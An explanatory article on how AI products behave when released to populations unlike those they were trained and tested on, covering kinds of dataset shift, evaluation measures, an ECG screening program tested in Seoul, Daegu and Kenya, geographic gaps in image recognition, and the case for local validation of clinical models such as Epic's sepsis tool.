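# When an AI product tested on one population is released to another

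## What changes when a product moves to a new population

Developers train an AI product on examples from particular people in particular places and usually test it on similar examples, but companies then sell it more widely. For example, heart-screening software trained on data from Korean patients is used on recordings made in Kenya, a driving system operates on roads its engineers never saw, and people write in Swahili to a chat assistant whose makers tested it mostly in English. The product can behave differently because the people, the right answers, or the surroundings differ. Machine-learning researchers call this problem dataset shift or distribution shift. In medicine, researchers check for it through external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from a place or group that its builders did not use.

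### One product in three places

AiTiALVSD, a program from the Seoul company Medical AI, reads an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and gives a score from 0 to 100. A high score means that the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, probably pumps too weakly. Doctors normally check this with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs more and needs trained staff. *Prediction of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Lee and Jung, 2026) reports that the developers built the program with several hundred thousand ECGs paired with such scans, all from Korean hospitals, and that the Korean regulator cleared it. The developers set the alarm at a score of 9.7 because that caught about 90% of the people with the condition in their own data. In March 2026, Medical AI (2026) reported that it had approvals in six countries and that 250 hospitals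 and screening centres used its products.

Rhee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence–Driven Electrocardiogram Screening for Asymptomatic Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, ran the program on 60,711 ECGs from adults who had booked a health check at a Seoul clinic. It raised a false alarm for about 6 in 1,000 people without the condition. A second team tested the program at eight health facilities in Kenya, using the developers' threshold (European Society of Cardiology, 2025). Figures in UT Southwestern's *AI-powered electrocardiogram detects early signs of heart failure* (2026) suggest that the false alarm rate there was about 206 in 1,000.

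A population is defined by who is tested and under what conditions, and country is only a rough proxy for that. When Lee and Jung applied the same version, with the same threshold, in an emergency department in the Korean city of Daegu, the rate was about 165 in 1,000. For this purpose, emergency patients in Daegu are more like clinic patients in Kenya than like healthy people having a check-up in Seoul.

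The *source population* is the people, places and conditions on which a system was trained or tested. The *target population* is the people, places and conditions in which someone plans to release it. *Population shift* is any difference between the two that can change how the system behaves.

### Three kinds of shift

Write X for what goes into the system (an ECG, a photograph, a typed question) and Y for the right answer. P(X) describes how often each kind of input turns up, and P(Y) how often each right answer does. P(Y|X) is the probability of each answer given a particular input, and P(X|Y) describes what the inputs look like among cases that share an answer. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as any difference between source and target in the joint distribution P(X,Y), which factors in two ways:

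P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y)

The standard kinds of shift come from changing one factor and holding its partner still.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, a camera system trained to recognize road signs in summer might be used in winter, when the signs are half covered in snow. The mix of images is new, but the correct label for a stop sign is still "stop sign".

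Under *label shift*, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. For example, flu is common in January and rare in July, but it causes much the same cough and fever in both months.

Under *concept shift*, P(Y|X) itself changes. A form-reading program should record "03/04" as the third of April in London and the fourth of March in New York, but the input alone doesn't show which date is correct.

Label shift and concept shift are easy to confuse because both change P(Y|X). Under label shift, for example, a cough in January is more likely to be flu than an identical cough in July. That change follows entirely from the new label frequencies, so anyone who knows them can calculate it, whereas under concept shift someone has to find out what the new right answers are. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also separate the kinds of shift by the direction of cause. They use "covariate shift" only for problems where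 the inputs determine the answer, and "label shift" only for problems where the answer produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms.

Concept shift can come from a difference in definitions. Cardiologists measure the ventricle by its ejection fraction, the share of its blood that it pumps out at each beat. Rhee and colleagues counted people with a fraction of 40% or less as ill. *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction*, a study of an American program in two Russian cities, used a cutoff of 35%. The same ECG from a person at 38% would therefore be labelled ill in the first study and well in the second. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls changes of this sort annotation shift and says that correcting them may require tedious relabelling of the data.

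In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that combinations of different kinds of shift were rarer than single kinds, and considered them impossible to solve. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, hold that combinations are more common than not in healthcare. The Korean and Kenyan figures, worked through below, support the later view.

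Butler and colleagues also show why naming the shift may not be enough to fix it. They imagine that a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs look different there, treat this as covariate shift, and reweight the source data to match, but this barely helps. The two hospitals use different monitors, which produce different numbers for the same patient, so the remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

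Unlabelled data from the target population cannot always show which shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that a new scanner and a new rate of disease can change a model's outputs in similar ways. It offers a method for identifying which of these two changes has occurred, or whether both have, but the method does not identify concept shift.

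### When the source has no such cases

All of this assumes that source and target can be compared input by input. *Overlap* is the condition that every kind of input found in the target also occurs in the source, so P(X) is above zero in the source wherever it is above zero in the target. Without overlap, a claim that P(Y|X) has stayed the same has no support for the missing inputs, because the source has no cases from which to learn P(Y|X). *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) notes that existing measures of change in P(Y|X) are ill-defined where the two sets of inputs do not coincide, and proposes comparing pairs of points, one from each population. This gives a definite number, but the result still depends on which source cases are chosen to stand in for the missing ones.

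Overlap can also be very small. *Using artificial intelligence on dermatology conditions in Uganda* (Kamulegeya, Bwanika and colleagues, 2023) tested a skin app trained on 63,237 images, an estimated 5–10% of which showed black skin. The app's maker reported that the right diagnosis was among its top five suggestions 69.9% of the time. The figure was 17% on 123 images from a Ugandan telehealth service. Fungal infections were the largest group, making up more than a quarter of the images, and the app got none of them right.

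The paper attributes the result to training images that were mostly of light skin, which is probably part of the explanation. But the mix of diseases also differed, and general practitioners had set the correct answers by looking at photographs. We can't tell from a single drop from 69.9% to 17% how much each factor contributed.

### The measures

Of the 60,711 recordings in the Seoul data, 32 came from people with a weak ventricle. The program flagged 29 of those 32, and it also flagged 348 of the other 60,679.

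*Sensitivity* is the share of ill people whom the test flags, here 29 of 32, or 90.6%. *Specificity* is the share of well people whom it does not flag, here 99.4%. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are ill, here 29 of 377, or 7.7%. *Negative predictive value* is the share of unflagged people who are well.

*Accuracy* is the share of all answers that are right, and the *error rate* is the share that are wrong. When few people are ill, a program can have high accuracy and still miss most of them. The program's accuracy in Seoul was 99.4%, but a rule that declared everybody healthy would have scored 99.95% without finding anyone who was ill. In the Russian study, only 0.6% of subjects were ill, compared with 7.8% in the American data behind the program. At the original threshold, the program had an accuracy of 97.0% in that study but a sensitivity of 26.9%,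 which means it missed nearly three in four ill people.

Unlike sensitivity and specificity, the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) doesn't depend on where the developers put the threshold. It measures only how well the scores rank people. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen well one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

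*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the people it gives a 10% risk will turn out to be ill. A model can rank people perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it predicts twice the true risk for everyone.

Here is the heart program in all three places, at the same threshold.

| Place | Share ill | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
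|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-check clinic, Seoul | 0.054% | 0.973 | 90.6% | 99.4% | 7.7% |
| Emergency department, Daegu | 11.7% | 0.934 | 88.3% | 83.5% | 41.5% |
| Eight health facilities, Kenya | 14.1% | 0.96 | 95.6% | 79.4% | about 43% (calculated) |

The *performance gap* is performance in the source minus performance in the target, on the same measure. Between Seoul and Kenya, the gap in specificity is 20 points. The gap in AUC is about 0.01, which means little because the Seoul figure is based on 32 cases. Sensitivity and PPV were higher in Kenya, so those gaps are negative. Because the size and sign of the gap depend on the measure, anyone who reports "the gap" without naming the measure can choose the result they prefer.

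Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), who include two executives of Medical AI, addressed this in *Reply*, an answer to a letter about the Seoul study. They agreed that the ranking had carried over to Kenya but the threshold had not, and recommended setting the threshold on local data. The Kenyans whom the program wrongly flagged had thicker heart muscle and more past heart attacks than one would expect of healthy people. Lee, Kwon and colleagues acknowledged that some of these people may have had another kind of heart disease that triggered the alarm, and that moving the threshold will not fix those errors. They also said that 32 cases were too few for a useful estimate of calibration.

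Setting a local threshold also requires *target labels*, which are verified correct answers for cases from the target population. A buyer may have none. Some products don't let the buyer set a threshold at all. Oladele, Alimi and Olugbara (2026), in *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection*, note that the first autonomous systems cleared for diabetic eye screening give a yes-or-no referral at a fixed threshold.

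### The same test where illness is rarer

PPV can fall sharply even when the model and the signs of illness stay the same. Suppose a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is given to 1,000 people, 20% of whom are ill. It flags 180 of the 200 ill people and 80 of the 800 well ones, so 180 of the 260 flagged people are ill, a PPV of 69%.

Now move it to a place where 2% are ill. The test flags 18 of the 20 ill people and 98 of the 980 well ones, and the PPV is 18 out of 116, about 16%. Five alarms in six are now false. Accuracy is 90% in both places, so a report that gave only accuracy would show no change at all. In general, with prevalence (the share of people who are ill) written as π,

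PPV = sensitivity · π / [sensitivity · π + (1 − specificity) · (1 − π)]

Predicted probabilities also become inaccurate when the share of people who are ill changes. Suppose a model calibrated where 20% are ill gives someone a 50% risk. Under pure label shift, a person's odds of illness change in proportion to the population's odds, so where 2% are ill, someone with the same prediction has a true risk of about 7.5%. The ranking of patients stays the same, so AUC does not reveal the error.

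Real products show the effect. In *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of software that detects bleeding in the brain, the positive predictive value (PPV) was only 50–61% among unselected emergency patients. A low PPV does not necessarily mean that the model has failed. *Predicting HIV viral non-suppression in Uganda* tested its models clinic by clinic and found weak results more often in clinics where non-suppression was rare. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty* recommends reporting predictive values at the prevalence expected in the intended setting.

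The formula can also check whether label shift is the only change. With the Seoul sensitivity and specificity and the Kenyan prevalence, it predicts a PPV of about 96%, but the Kenyan figures give 43%. So the frequency of illness was not the only thing that changed. The ECGs of people *without* a weak ventricle also looked different, which cannot happen under pure label shift.

Even the 43% figure calls for caution, because it comes only from the 1,444 patients who had an ultrasound scan. The reported rates imply that the program flagged about 31% of them, compared with 18.3% of the full group of nearly 6,000, so the scanned patients were probably sicker than the usual visitor to those facilities. The company Medical AI supplied the software for the Kenyan study, and its staff co-wrote the Seoul study.

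### Groups nobody has tested

Much of the writing on unequal AI performance compares groups who all took part in the test. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, a typical example, gave four apps the same number of images in each of three bands of skin tone. The apps were right 25.0% of the time on the lightest band and 18.4% on the darkest, a difference of nine answers out of 136 per band, which could be due to chance. Still, because both groups were tested, a clinic where 90% of patients have the darkest skin and the rest the lightest can weight the two figures and expect about 19% accuracy, provided its patients resemble those in the test.

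If a group was never tested, there is no figure for it to weight. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying shift, makes a similar distinction about training data. It uses "subpopulation shift" for cases where the same groups appear in training and in use but in different proportions, and "domain generalization" for cases where the groups in use never appeared in training. A group can be missing from the training data but present in the test, and the test then at least measures how much performance suffers. The harder case, and the subject here, is a group missing from the test.

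A product's success in one population is weaker evidence about a new one than it seems. *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026) trained models to predict childhood anaemia in one country at a time and tested each in 15 others, covering 240 ordered pairs of countries. The choice of countries affected performance more than the choice of model, and when a model trained in country A did well in country B, a model trained in B did not necessarily do as well in A.

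People disagree about what evidence, from the source population and elsewhere, justifies releasing a product to the target population. There are five main answers. The first is that broader training data and stronger models close the gap, so a developer whose data covers enough of the world need not test the product in every part of it. Many clinicians and statisticians instead want local validation, a test on data from the place of use, before anybody relies on the product there. A third answer is that developers can predict performance from unlabelled target inputs and a stated assumption about the kind of shift, before anyone has verified an answer locally. Those who distrust such predictions ask for a guarantee that holds for the worst target population within a stated range. The fifth answer is that the setting matters as much as the model, so the evidence has to cover the staff, equipment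 and routines around the model. Retinal screening in Thailand is a standard example of this view.

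## The view that broader data and stronger models close the gap

On this view, a product fails in a new population mainly because its training data didn't cover that population. If developers train on data from more of the world, fewer of the new population's inputs will be unlike the training data. PLACE's *AI Has a Geography Problem* gives an example from mapping. Houses in the Caribbean often have flat concrete roofs because these withstand hurricanes. Models trained largely on images from North America, where roofs are mostly pitched, have sometimes classified these houses as parking lots. PLACE wants developers to train one stronger model on images from Virginia, Lilongwe, Abuja and Tongatapu, instead of a separate model for each country. PLACE collects such images with governments in Africa, the Caribbean, the Pacific and South Asia, so it has an interest in this view being accepted.

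The other part of the case is that models that do better in the source population usually do better in the target population too, even when their developers had no data from the target. If that always held, a company could make a heart-screening program work better in Kenya by improving its performance in Korea.

Supporters tend to conflate three claims: that performance in the target population improves, that the performance gap shrinks, and that the product becomes good enough to use there. One can be true without the others. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 95% in the source population and from 70% to 75% in the target population. Accuracy in the target population has improved, but the gap is still 20 points, and whether 75% is enough depends on what people use the product for.

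### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence that source and target performance rise together comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models on data from source populations, varying the type of model, its settings, the amount of data and the length of training. For each pair of source and target populations, they tested the models on new examples from both and plotted each model as a dot, with source accuracy on the horizontal axis and target accuracy on the vertical one. For many pairs, the dots formed a nearly straight line, usually below the diagonal that marks equal accuracy on both populations. Existing theory limited how far the dots could fall from the diagonal but did not predict that they would form a line.

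The line is straightest when both axes are transformed. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a plot of one accuracy against another tends to bend near the top. Miller and colleagues replaced each accuracy with its probit, the value below which a standard normal variable falls with that probability. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so going from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as going from 50% to 84%.

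R² measures how well such a line fits, as the share of the variation in target results that the line accounts for. For ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, R² was 0.996 when the target was a new set of photographs collected in the same way. For satellite images it was 0.984, although the target images came from later years and accuracy was measured in the worst-performing region of the world.

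Miller and colleagues explain the slope with a simplified case. Two classes are equally common, and the inputs in each form a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, with centres at μ and −μ and spread σ. In the target, μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the spread becomes γσ. A linear classifier projects each input onto some direction θ, which we can take to have length 1. Its source accuracy is then Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and its target accuracy is Φ((αθ·μ + βθ·Δ)/γσ). In many dimensions, a random direction lies almost at right angles to any θ chosen without knowledge of it, so the term with Δ nearly vanishes. That leaves

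probit(target accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · probit(source accuracy)

Here α is how much of the difference between the classes remains in the new population, and γ is how much the noise grows. Neither depends on the classifier, so very different models can fall on the same line.

A gap can remain even when the line slopes upward. The table gives an example with a slope of 0.7, a value the paper uses in a simulation.

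| Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Gap (points) | Target errors per source error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65.5% | 61.0% | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 84.1% | 75.8% | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| 97.7% | 91.9% | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| 99.9% | 98.2% | 1.7 | 13 |

Results for the target population improve in every row, but the gap between the two populations nearly doubles before it narrows. In the last row the gap is only 1.7 points, but people in the target population still get about 13 times as many errors.

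More data from the source moved models up the same line, but data from elsewhere sometimes put them on a different one. In the simplified case, a model can rise above the line if its training data contain information about Δ, the direction in which the target differs from the source. This is the broader-data argument in mathematical form. In practice, pretraining on ImageNet put models that identify animals in camera-trap photographs on a different line, but models that classify satellite images stayed on the old one. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints helps with cameras at new sites but does little for pictures all taken from overhead. Broader data therefore probably help only if they cover the way the target differs.

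The pattern also has exceptions, including a medical one. Among models that found tumours in tissue slides with 95% accuracy in the source, accuracy on slides from a hospital absent from the training data ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The hospitals stained and scanned the tissue differently. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relationship, so that models with better source accuracy do worse in the target.

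Chest X-rays fall in between. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) compared 44 models on an American source collection and on X-rays from Vietnam, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.80 on the probit scale. That leaves more than a third of the variation between models unexplained. Even a perfect correlation only helps to choose between models. Predicting a model's score in the target population requires knowing the line that relates source scores to target scores, and Miller and colleagues fitted theirs using labelled target data.

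### TableShift

Most of these models classified pictures. Hospitals, banks and governments often use tables in which each row describes a person. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from public data. One task is to predict whether a diabetic patient will return to hospital within 30 days. In each task the source and target differ in one respect, such as region, school or type of insurance. They compared 19 methods, trying 100 combinations of settings for each.

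For well-tuned standard models, the gap ranged from 1.25 points, for predicting people's income in other regions, to 34.5 points, for predicting whether pupils at other schools would get their next answer right. All three tasks that tested models in other regions had gaps below 3 points. Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks with a statistically significant gap, so these figures don't show how common gaps are.

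Source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and models. Some of that correlation must come from easy tasks being easy in both populations, so it is weaker support than it seems for improving a particular product. The size of the gap had a correlation of about 0.7 with the change in how often each answer occurred. Source accuracy and this change together accounted for 99% of the variation in target accuracy. A developer could not learn how common the outcome is in the target population from a larger sample of the source population.

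No method consistently beat ordinary decision-tree models, and none eliminated the gaps. Training methods designed for robustness shrank the gaps somewhat, but they did this by lowering accuracy on the source population, without raising it on the target population. A smaller gap therefore doesn't prove that a product is better, since a developer can get one by making the product less accurate on the source population.

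Newer models have not narrowed the gap much. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, pretrained to handle new tables without further training. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tested two versions on data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. Both versions lost about 1.5 points of average accuracy when moved to another state. There, accuracy averaged 78% overall but only 64% in the worst-performing group. The newer version raised that group's accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

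### Household objects around the world

Researchers have studied the effect of geography longest in image recognition. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2017 analysis by Shreya Shankar and colleagues, which suggested that a classifier's confidence about some kinds of object depended on where the photograph came from. DeVries and colleagues tested six systems, including the commercial services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and IBM, on photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries. American annotators judged whether any of a system's top five labels was right.

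Accuracy was about 10 points lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for homes with incomes above $3,500. It was about 15 to 20 points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. All six systems labelled a picture of soap from Nepal as food. DeVries and colleagues attributed much of this to the training collections. Researchers had built them by searching the web with English words, which produced few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia.

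The photographs came from Dollar Street, a project that documents everyday life at different incomes. *No Filter* (2024) describes a later version with 38,479 images of 289 household items from 63 countries, each tagged with the family's monthly income. A second collection, introduced by *GeoDE* (2023), has about 61,000 images in 40 classes from six world regions. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) reports that all 45 of Dollar Street's Canadian images come from one household, and that most of its European homes are well off while about half of its African homes are not. This unevenness makes it hard to separate the effect of region from that of income.

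*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested 98 models on both collections to check whether a decade of progress had narrowed regional differences. The models ranged from early networks to the largest versions of CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions. Stronger models were more accurate in every region. But on Dollar Street, accuracy rose almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa, and the gap between them more than tripled from the weakest models to the strongest. On GeoDE there was no clear trend, and the gaps were much smaller. The best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0 points on Dollar Street and 6.5 on GeoDE.

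The gap tripled partly because a model that is wrong nearly everywhere has little room for a gap, which can then grow as accuracy rises towards the middle of the scale, as in the table above. The difference can still harm an African user, but the trend need not continue. *DataComp* (2023) also found that models trained on a broad range of web images had a smaller gap for the worst-off group on Dollar Street than an older network trained on ImageNet.

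Richards and colleagues got their best result with data chosen to be representative. They used Dollar Street pictures to retrain only the last layer of a model pretrained on ImageNet, the part that turns image features into labels. On other Dollar Street pictures, accuracy rose from 23% to 77% and the regional gap fell from 17.1 points to 5.5. On GeoDE, which they had not used for retraining, the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6. Because retraining one layer made such a large difference, the earlier layers had probably already learned much of what distinguishes these objects.

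### A hundred billion images

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this view so far. The Google DeepMind researchers collected 100 billion images with accompanying text, ten times as many as in the largest previously reported dataset. They trained models on 1, 10 and 100 billion examples with the same amount of computation, repeating examples in the smaller sets.

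One study reports that increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion examples did little for standard Western-centred tests but significantly improved results on tests of cultural diversity. Most of that improvement was in guessing where a photograph came from, which is not what most users need. On the Dollar Street dataset, the largest model's error rate fell from 59.1% to 53.7% for guessing the location, but only from 48.6% to 47.4% for naming the objects.

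Wang and colleagues also conclude that more data reduced unequal performance. Their figures, in percentage points, support this better for regions than for incomes.

| Gap | Model size | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income groups, Dollar Street | Small | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| | Medium | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| | Large | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| World regions, GeoDE | Small | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
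| | Medium | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| | Large | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

With a hundred times more data, the income gap fell by 3.5 points for the small model and hardly changed for the others. The regional gap started small and shrank at every model size.

A dataset can also be large without being broad. Developers often filter web data to keep the images whose captions fit best, and Wang and colleagues found that such filters improved results on Western-centred tests but worsened them on tests of cultural diversity. Even a deliberately varied mixture can come mostly from one language. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) used text in 109 languages but took 90% of their training pairs from English web pages.

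Some of the income gap may come from how images are labelled rather than from how many a model trains on. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used language models to compare Dollar Street's labels with what the pictures show and found a mismatch in about 38% of cases. The dataset labels a clay pot for keeping food cool as a "refrigerator", and a straw mat as a "bed". When Nwatu and colleagues replaced the names with functions, such as "object used for sleeping", the gap between richer and poorer homes typically shrank by 6 points for CLIP and 11 for SigLIP 2, though the models also found fewer of the right pictures overall. The result suggests that part of the measured gap is a disagreement over names, which training on more photographs of straw mats would not fix.

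A larger model can also improve much more at describing cultural concepts in words than at recognising them in images. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on both tasks with the same concepts. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 scored about 29 points higher than the 4-billion one on description but only 11 points higher on recognition. For Qwen3-VL, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, the gains were 21 points and less than 2. Newer models may do better, but a buyer who judged these two families by their written answers would have greatly overestimated how much the larger versions improved with images.

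Better models and more data have usually improved results for people in poorer places, but they have not reliably narrowed the gap with richer places.

### Good enough to use

A product that is right 75% of the time might be accurate enough to organise a photo album but not nearly accurate enough to aid people with impaired vision, two uses that DeVries and colleagues mention. Whether a product is good enough depends on the standard set for its use and on how it scores where people will use it.

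A high score in one place is a poor substitute for testing in another. *EuraGovExam* (2026) gave 28 vision-language models images of questions from real civil service exams. Gemini-3-Pro scored 96.1% on Taiwan's and 31.3% on Japan's. The exams differ, so the figures don't isolate the effect of place, but a Japanese ministry that had seen only the Taiwanese result would have greatly overestimated how well the model would do on Japan's exams.

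Other recent tests give a more moderate picture. In *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), which asks geographical questions, every model answering from memory scored 1.0 to 5.8 points higher on high-income regions. *ValueGround* (2026) tested whether models could match pictures to the values typical of a country. Gemini-3-Flash came first in 11 of 13 countries, which fits the claim that a stronger model is stronger nearly everywhere, but most models did relatively badly on Mexico, Turkey, India, Brazil and Russia. Some commercial systems exceed 90% on *Global PIQA* (2025), a text-based commonsense test in more than 100 languages, though differences between languages remain. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) found that models did poorly on questions about African cultural images even when the questions were in English, so even the best available models may not be good enough.

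This view is strongest when developers add data from the kind of place they mean to serve, as Richards and colleagues did when they retrained on labelled pictures from homes around the world. With little extra work, these developers can also check whether the added data has worked, by holding back some of the labelled examples from training and testing on them.

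## The view that every place needs its own test

Many clinicians and statisticians would require each place to test the product on its own cases before relying on it. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. They want each hospital to test a model before switching it on and to repeat the test for as long as the model is in use.

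People who hold this view object that good external validation results from one or two hospitals often become the whole case for releasing a model, because researchers rarely take the next step they should, which is to study whether the model helps patients. Researchers often pick those hospitals because their data are available, whether or not they resemble the hospitals that will buy the product. A vendor may then sell the same model across several continents.

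### Why a good result expires

In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) give three reasons why no test can validate a prediction model permanently: patients differ between places, measurements differ too, and both change over time.

One of their examples is a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will die. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval, the range likely to contain the result for a new group, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. Calibration varied even more. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths averaged 0.65, with an interval from 0.23 to 1.89. Even with all 24 results, staff at another hospital couldn't have known whether the model would predict about four times as many deaths as occurred there or only about half as many.

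Differences in measurement can be harder to see. A model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays had an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and how urgently the doctor had ordered the X-ray, it dropped to 0.52, which is close to guessing. Much of the model's apparent skill had come from clues about the hospital, which differ from one hospital to another.

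A model's predictions can become less accurate over time, as happened with EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, its average predicted risk was 5.6% and actual mortality was 4.1%. By 2011, it predicted 7.6% and actual mortality was 2.8%. The AUC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that tracked only AUC would have missed the growing error. A useful model can even make its own predictions less accurate, because if doctors successfully treat the patients it flags, fewer of them fall ill than it predicted.

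Youssef and Van Calster disagree about what to do with external validation. *All models are local* (2023), a longer version of Youssef and colleagues' argument, suggests that it may not even be necessary. Van Calster and colleagues want much more of it, at many sites, as well as a local test before use. Their position seems better, because a buyer can learn from results at many sites how much performance varies, and therefore how risky it would be to skip the local test. Skipping it would have been very risky for the COVID-19 model. If dozens of varied sites had all reported similar good results, a small local check might be enough, although Van Calster and colleagues point out that even those results would guarantee nothing about the next site.

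### Inputs that record what staff do

Youssef and colleagues think the problem is worst for models with operational inputs, which describe how a hospital delivers care. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a lactate blood test only when they suspect sepsis. A model trained there will learn that the order itself is a warning sign. At a hospital that runs the test on everyone it admits, the same order gives no information about the patient. More data from the first hospital would not fix this problem, which is called concept shift.

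A model that predicts readmission shouldn't be expected to work equally well everywhere. If one did work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, Youssef and colleagues write, one would have to ask how, since the patients, the care and the record-keeping are so different.

Some evidence on this comes from Epic Systems, an American company that sells hospital record software with built-in prediction models. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 22 outside tests of these models. Epic reported an AUC of 0.73 for its readmission model. Three hospitals around Duke University found 0.72 to 0.76, and a hospital in Lucerne, Switzerland, found 0.69. But among 467 Duke patients receiving antibiotics outside hospital, the AUC was 0.51. The model ranked patients only slightly less accurately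 in Switzerland than Epic had reported, but little better than chance in one group of American patients. The Swiss hospital would still have had to check calibration, which AUC doesn't measure.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model did more than any other product to make people want local tests. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays, and about one alert in eight was correct, yet it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

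Population shift explains only part of that difference. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and removed scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently.

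A study of nine hospitals in one network, which Patel and colleagues include, gives better evidence that place matters. The sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 at one hospital to 0.72 at two others. But Epic's deterioration index, which predicts death or a move to intensive care, did almost as well in outside tests as in Epic's own, with a pooled result of 0.79 compared with Epic's 0.80.

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. For each health system, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

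| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The four health systems needed very different thresholds even though all were large, in the same country, and using the same product with local tuning.

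The new version did better than the old one at all four. The tuning's share of the improvement is unknown, because nobody tested the new version without it and Epic had also changed the type of model. The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis within their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory, so the share of patients the model can help depends on how fast a hospital completes its blood tests.

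### How a local test works

The hospital first has to decide what counts as a right answer and how well the product must perform. As the sepsis case shows, it should do this before anyone looks at results. The measured performance also depends on the method of counting. At Emory, the new sepsis model had an AUC of 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted each visit once, but 0.76 when they counted every prediction made during the stay.

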